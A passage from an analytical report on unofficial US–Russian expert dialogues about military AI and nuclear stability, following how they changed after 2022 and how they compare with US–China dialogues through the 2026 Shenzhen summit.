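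In his signed paper for the report, Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, did not expect AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, since states would keep improving their forces as well. More surprisingly, he told his American audience that Russia could do without two weapons it had unveiled with great fanfare in 2018. He argued that there was no realistic scenario in which Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, would add to deterrence, and that Poseidon was not effective enough. He favored freezing Poseidon's development if it became an obstacle to a new treaty.

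The practical recommendations were mostly about communication and restraint:

- Neither country should interfere with the other's command or early-warning systems.
- They should give notice of cyber exercises and set up hotlines for the Baltic and the Black Sea.
- They should create an online version of the centre for exchanging data that they agreed on in 2000 and never made work.
- Both should remove from their doctrines the option of answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

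The last of these would have required a change in Russia's published doctrine, and four participants in the dialogue had spent their careers in the Russian armed forces. Stepanova did not say whether they all supported it.

### Cyberattacks at IMEMO, broader talks at RIAC

Natalia Romashkina, who heads IMEMO's work on information security, was another of the dialogue's experts. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022) dealt with information and communications technology and the danger that a cyberattack on military networks could start a nuclear war by accident. She wanted Russia and the United States to sign a political commitment not to launch cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems.

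Cyberattacks are a different problem from AI because they need an attacker, whereas a machine-learning model can misread satellite data without any interference. The two overlap when hackers use AI or corrupt the data a model relies on, but a government could keep Romashkina's promise and still receive a false alarm from its own software. Her example, a Russian exercise in September 2021, involved no AI. Signal troops in the Kemerovo region noticed a simulated attempt to falsify orders, blocked the channel by hand and switched to backup lines.

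Romashkina conceded that verifying limits on cyber weapons might seem impossible, and that the Russian Foreign Ministry thought it was too early for binding agreements. In 2020, IMEMO had published a Russian-language book on information technologies and strategic stability that she wrote with A. S. Markov and Stefanovich.

The joint meetings of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) had a wider scope than military AI. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organisation, reported that it held a conference with RIAC in July 2020 on the core problems in US–Russian relations. RIAC's *Recommendations for Reducing Conflict Risks Discussed at Russia-NATO International Expert Dialogue Meeting* describes an expert dialogue between Russia and NATO countries that November on how to reduce the risk of conflict.

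Other dialogues also concentrated on treaties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) listed papers on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START, including one by Esin, from a Track 1.5 meeting that December. CSIS's *U.S.-Russia Relations at a Crossroads*, an account of another expert meeting, mentions new technologies in passing, as a reason to update arms control.

### The official dialogue of 2021

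On 16 June 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva and launched an official strategic stability dialogue to prepare the ground for future arms control. Ryabkov led the Russian delegation and Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, led the American one. Romashkina writes that they held rounds on 28 July and 30 September and agreed to form two working groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". According to Podvig (2024), the delegations met only three times before the United States paused the talks over the invasion of Ukraine.

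AI does not appear in either account of the agenda. Russia wanted to negotiate on the basis of a "security equation" covering everything that affects strategic stability. Podvig lists its usual contents as nuclear and non-nuclear strategic weapons, missile defence and outer space. Romashkina adds cybersecurity, on which the two countries' security councils were holding separate consultations. The second working group's name was broad enough to cover AI, and the delegations may have raised it in private.

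There is little evidence that experts influenced these talks. Ivanov wrote only that the official priorities "resonated well" with the officers' topics. Two of the four sessions took place before the summit, so influence was possible, but arms control and cybersecurity were obvious priorities anyway. By the third session, on 21 June, the summit was over and the officers were commenting on it (Stimson Center, 2021).

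Margoev's 2019 report is a better candidate for having influenced policy. It called for an extension of New START, new strategic stability talks, and a reaffirmation of the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The two governments had done all three by the end of July 2021. Ryabkov had also been in touch with the PIR Center, as his theses for the 2019 seminar show. But many other people wanted the same steps, the 1985 statement was already 36 years old, and none of the three steps concerned AI.

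Podvig and Romashkina, in their reports of the talks, mention neither Kozyulin's plan for declaring unmanned systems nor the advice in Stepanova's overview to keep AI out of nuclear command. Romashkina's own proposal is closer to what Moscow wanted to discuss, which included cyberattacks on military command systems. But she presents this as the existing Russian position, so the institute may have taken the idea from the ministry.

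## What stopped and what continued after February 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within two days the US State Department suspended the official strategic stability dialogue. The delegations had last met in January. Bugos (2022) reported in *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* that Biden and Putin both expressed support for such talks in June, but that neither government had a plan to resume them. Before talks resumed, Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, wanted a sign of Russian good faith and a reason to expect more than "just another meeting in Geneva".

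The retired officers' dialogue held all four of its online sessions before the invasion. The Stimson Center published the report by Ivanov and colleagues in August 2022, with a note that most of the activities the report cited for reducing tensions had stopped once the fighting began. The note seems to cover government talks as well as expert meetings, so it is weak evidence of how many unofficial dialogues ended.

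### Travel, law and money

Travel became a problem at once. PIR Center's *Track II Dialogue A Year After The Summit In Geneva* (2022) says that dialogue meetings were no longer possible in countries that Russia deemed unfriendly. Russia's list included the United States, Switzerland and all of the European Union. This ruled out two of the four cities where SIPRI had held its workshops, Stockholm and New York, and left Beijing and Colombo. Russians could still join video calls, but a retired general is unlikely to voice doubts about his country's radars on a call that any participant might be recording.

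The legal risks also grew. In April 2022 the Russian Justice Ministry forced the Carnegie Moscow Center, which had hosted the 2017 forum on strategic stability, to close. Under a 2015 law, prosecutors can declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", and a Russian who then takes part in its work risks a fine or prison.

Western funding for work on the subject continued. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which had paid for SIPRI's workshops, also paid for a paper on military AI and nuclear escalation that SIPRI published in June 2025. The paper, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, mainly covers AI outside nuclear forces, such as software that advises commanders in a conventional war. Its sources on how Poseidon, the Russian underwater drone, would operate are Topychkanov's 2019 chapter and a 2023 American magazine article.

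### Nuclear dialogue without AI

Russian and Western experts kept meeting, but mostly to discuss the war and the collapse of arms control. On 16 June 2022, a year to the day after Biden and Putin met in Geneva, the PIR Center held an online Track II seminar with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Experts from Russia, the United States, France and Switzerland attended. Many thought the chance of nuclear use was extremely low but above zero. They proposed studying specific ways the war could escalate instead of abstract threats, and some wanted to restore limits on conventional forces in Europe.

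One of the seminar's three subjects was "destabilizing weapons", which could have included AI, but PIR Center does not mention it. PIR Center says its earlier seminars with CSIS, which ran from 2019 to 2021, did cover military AI. The change may reflect the war in Ukraine, which by June 2022 had given participants a more urgent reason than AI to worry about nuclear war.

A year later Pugwash, an international disarmament organisation of scientists and other experts, held its second online roundtable on restarting US–Russian arms control. The participants were 15 experts and former officials from the United States, Russia and Europe. One proposal was to use an existing treaty, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, whose fourth article provides for "urgent consultations". The published summary covers New START, missile defence and long-range precision weapons, but not AI.

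The most useful part of the Pugwash discussion concerned the phrase "strategic defeat". Russian officials kept saying that the United States wanted to inflict one on Russia, and they used the phrase to explain why the war had to go on. The group suggested that American officials say publicly that they meant Russia must not change borders by force, and that nobody in Washington was discussing the break-up of Russia. American officials could clarify this easily and without a treaty, though it might not have persuaded the Kremlin, which had its own reasons for using the phrase.

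The roundtable took place on the eve of a speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia and China arms control talks without preconditions. Moscow called the announcement "important and positive". With so little time between the two events, the roundtable can hardly have influenced the speech.

RAND ran a longer project with American and Russian arms control specialists and published the results in January 2025. According to Russia Matters' summary, *Scenarios for the Future of US-Russia Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (2025), the group considered three futures for the next five to ten years. Relations could deteriorate to the brink of a direct clash, stabilise, or, as the group thought most likely, keep declining without a catastrophe. The group listed possible arms control measures for each future, including the worst. The summary does not name the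 Russ
ian participants or mention AI.

Samuel Charap, John Drennan and Julia Masterson, who wrote up the project for RAND, explained that the group had worked on scenarios because its members knew they could not agree on how to settle the current disputes and saw "no appetite in the capitals" for advice on how to do so. The American side did have links to government. Masterson had worked on arms control at the State Department, and Drennan's biography lists a post as Ukraine country director in the Pentagon's policy office.

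Russians also continued to write and speak for American institutions. In 2024 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published a volume on nuclear arms control, with one essay by Nadezhda Arbatova, a Russian specialist on European security, and one by George Perkovich, an American arms control scholar (Arbatova and Perkovich 2024). In early 2026 Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, joined a roundtable on the end of the nuclear arms control treaty New START at the invitation of the Stimson Center and the Oppenheimer Project, as heard on the podcast *The Trialogue*.

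### The Geneva roundtables on AI and nuclear command

The clearest exception is a dialogue series that the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, ran with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy from 2022 to 2024. It was for experts from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) reports four in-person meetings, several online conferences and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, supported the series.

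The last roundtable met in Geneva from 4 to 6 December 2024. According to the organisers, political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists came from the P5 countries, including Russia. The organisers name no participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Russians who attended were rocket officers or computer scientists, or whether they still lived in Russia. Russian attendance would mean that Moscow's objection to meetings in unfriendly countries had exceptions by then.

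The roundtable's first principle was that people should keep control of all nuclear decisions, including how they assess an AI system's output. A country that used probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source of information to compare with the result. This addresses Stefanovich's worry about commanders who depend on machines for their information. The group also wanted AI's decisions to be explainable to operators and consistent with the laws of war. It considered transparency between states ideal but hard to achieve, because the verification it would need did not look practical in the short term.

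Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in Lima a few weeks earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the participants discussed how to make that agreement work. Russia was not a party to it, so any Russian participants were helping to work out the details of a commitment between the United States and China.

### Russia's talks with China and Pakistan

The Russian government meanwhile discussed military AI with friendlier countries. Russian and Chinese officials met in Beijing in early 2024. According to South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*, the Russian Foreign Ministry said they discussed in detail how armed forces use AI and the two countries' doctrines. They agreed to coordinate more closely in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Russian side said the meeting had confirmed "the closeness"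 of their approaches.

The Chinese statement was less enthusiastic, listing AI alongside outer space and biosecurity without mentioning military uses. China had also repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which Russia opposed. The two governments agreed more easily on what they opposed. For example, neither had signed the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI.

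Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov led a delegation to Islamabad in April 2025 for the fifteenth round of a Russian–Pakistani consultative group on strategic stability, which dates from 2003. thinktank.pk's *Pakistan Think Tank Hosts High-Level Russia Security Delegation* lists AI, hypersonic weapons and cyber capabilities among the topics. The host was a research institute whose scholars took part, but the Russians were officials. Neither meeting replaced the forum SIPRI had offered, where a Russian expert could explain Perimetr to people whose governments it might target.

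### How the dialogues with China differ

The United States and China have had a regular expert dialogue on military AI, which the United States and Russia lack. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing started the dialogue in October 2019. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or online during the pandemic, with much the same teams throughout. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, led the American side.

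Both teams soon found that they used the same words differently, so they wrote a joint glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions. Kahl said the group was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in Lima. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with the progress. Neither showed how the idea had reached the presidents from the experts, and American officials had ruled out automated launch before the dialogue began.

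Official relations between Washington and Beijing were not much better than those with Moscow. The two governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The experts continued their dialogue, and by September 2026 they were urging both governments to prepare for a case in which an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network and left leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American and a Chinese view of which military uses of AI are acceptable.

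The same Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) describes two of the cases the participants worked through. In one, software that advised a navy mistook a civilian ship for a threat. In the other, they considered who would be responsible when an AI-enabled weapon on land did something nobody intended. The participants recommended starting with technical faults and exchanges of information about incidents, and inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers.

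The war explains part of the difference between the Russian and Chinese dialogues, but they also had different origins. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings series, said its organizers chose China because it and the United States led the world in AI, and they hoped that any norms the two countries worked out would later spread. Most of the Russian dialogues grew out of nuclear arms control, with AI as an added topic that was easy to drop in a crisis. Russia's weaker position in AI, which Kashin described in his SIPRI chapter, also gave Americans less reason to seek out its computer scientists.

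Russia's AI matters for nuclear risk even if it is not the best in the world, because Russia could put mediocre AI into an early-warning system.

### Arguments for and against continuing

Charap, Drennan and Masterson argue that the joint work mattered because the two governments had stopped almost all of their own. They thought that Russians and Americans still being able to agree on an analysis might matter as much as its contents. The PIR Center likewise considers informal contact invaluable when official talks are "defunct or frozen". Pugwash's discussion of "strategic defeat" supports this view, since it identified a specific misunderstanding and a way to correct it. The case for talking about AI is, if anything, stronger, because software is hard to inspect.

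Stewart's complaint about good faith concerned official talks, but it applies to experts as well. If Moscow does not intend to negotiate, it will not act on even a good proposal, and the RAND group admitted that neither government wanted to hear solutions. This is a strong argument against expecting results soon, but a weaker one against a dialogue meant to understand the other side or to have ideas ready for a later government.

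How much foreigners can learn depends partly on how freely the Russians can speak. The PIR Center, which works from the Foreign Ministry's priorities, displays a message in which Ryabkov thanks it for keeping up the US–Russian expert dialogue. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, thanks it for generating ideas. These messages are good evidence that the centre has readers in the ministry. They also support critics' fear that such meetings lend Moscow legitimacy, since officials of a government at war can present themselves as supporters of dialogue.

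Before the invasion, Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, could tell Americans under his own name that Russia did not need two of Putin's new weapons. The anonymous summaries from 2022 and 2023 contain nothing as blunt. Lukyanov, speaking publicly in 2026, called the Kremlin's position on New START "very rational". He may well have been right, but listeners could already learn that position from official statements.

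But dependence on a ministry is not a sufficient reason to stop. The Tsinghua centre does research for China's Foreign Ministry, and Brookings has worked with it since 2019. The better objection is that the Russians could be prosecuted at home for attending a meeting. Hosts can reduce this risk by not publishing participants' names, as the Geneva organisers did. It seems reasonable to let the Russians decide whether the risk is worth taking, and to stop publishing lists of names if they ask.

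### Nuclear talks and AI in 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025 Putin had proposed that Russia and the United States keep to its limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles for another year. At the Primakov Readings, an expert forum, in June 2026, Ryabkov told the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta and other media that Washington had signalled some interest in discussing strategic stability. But he said that there was no dialogue and that a full one would require a change in American policy towards Russia.

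AI attracted more interest than treaties did. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments might agree on AI in nuclear forces more easily than on other nuclear questions. It also argues that an agreement could stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, a response to those who think the technology moves too fast for agreements. It announces a project focused on what China and the United States might accept. Russia comes under "other nuclear powers", which is odd because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

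Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) shows him on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems that July, with speakers from the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI and Nagasaki University. None of the panellists came from a Russian institution.

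In November, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Russia and the United States were expected to resist, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

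*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting. By two in the morning, the majority had given up on a treaty mandate and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still refused. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. Løvold wants a treaty and harshly criticizes the result, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes an outcome with no firm commitment. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

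Kozyulin was right in 2019 to call a ban a distant prospect. The political declaration he suggested as a first step might have had a better chance, at least on nuclear command. On 11 November, days before the Geneva conference, the South China Morning Post reported that Russian, Chinese and American officials were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that negotiators preparing a summit in Shenzhen had set aside Ukraine and Korea and turned to AI as an area of possible consensus.

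Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) gives the reported aim as an agreement to control AI in the nuclear sphere. It also quotes the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, on China's opposition to putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda. This makes the report plausible, because AI would have given the three leaders a nuclear topic to discuss without counting China's warheads. But both newspapers were repeating a single anonymously sourced report, and neither indicates that an expert dialogue supplied the idea.

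Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev formula on nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI. The negotiators may have failed to agree on it, left it for the promised dialogue, or made less progress than the newspaper's sources thought.

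The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that there was also no timetable and that Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Kommersant also reports his view that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Russia had made the same demand for a broad agenda in 2021. Such an agenda would leave room for AI if the talks ever started.
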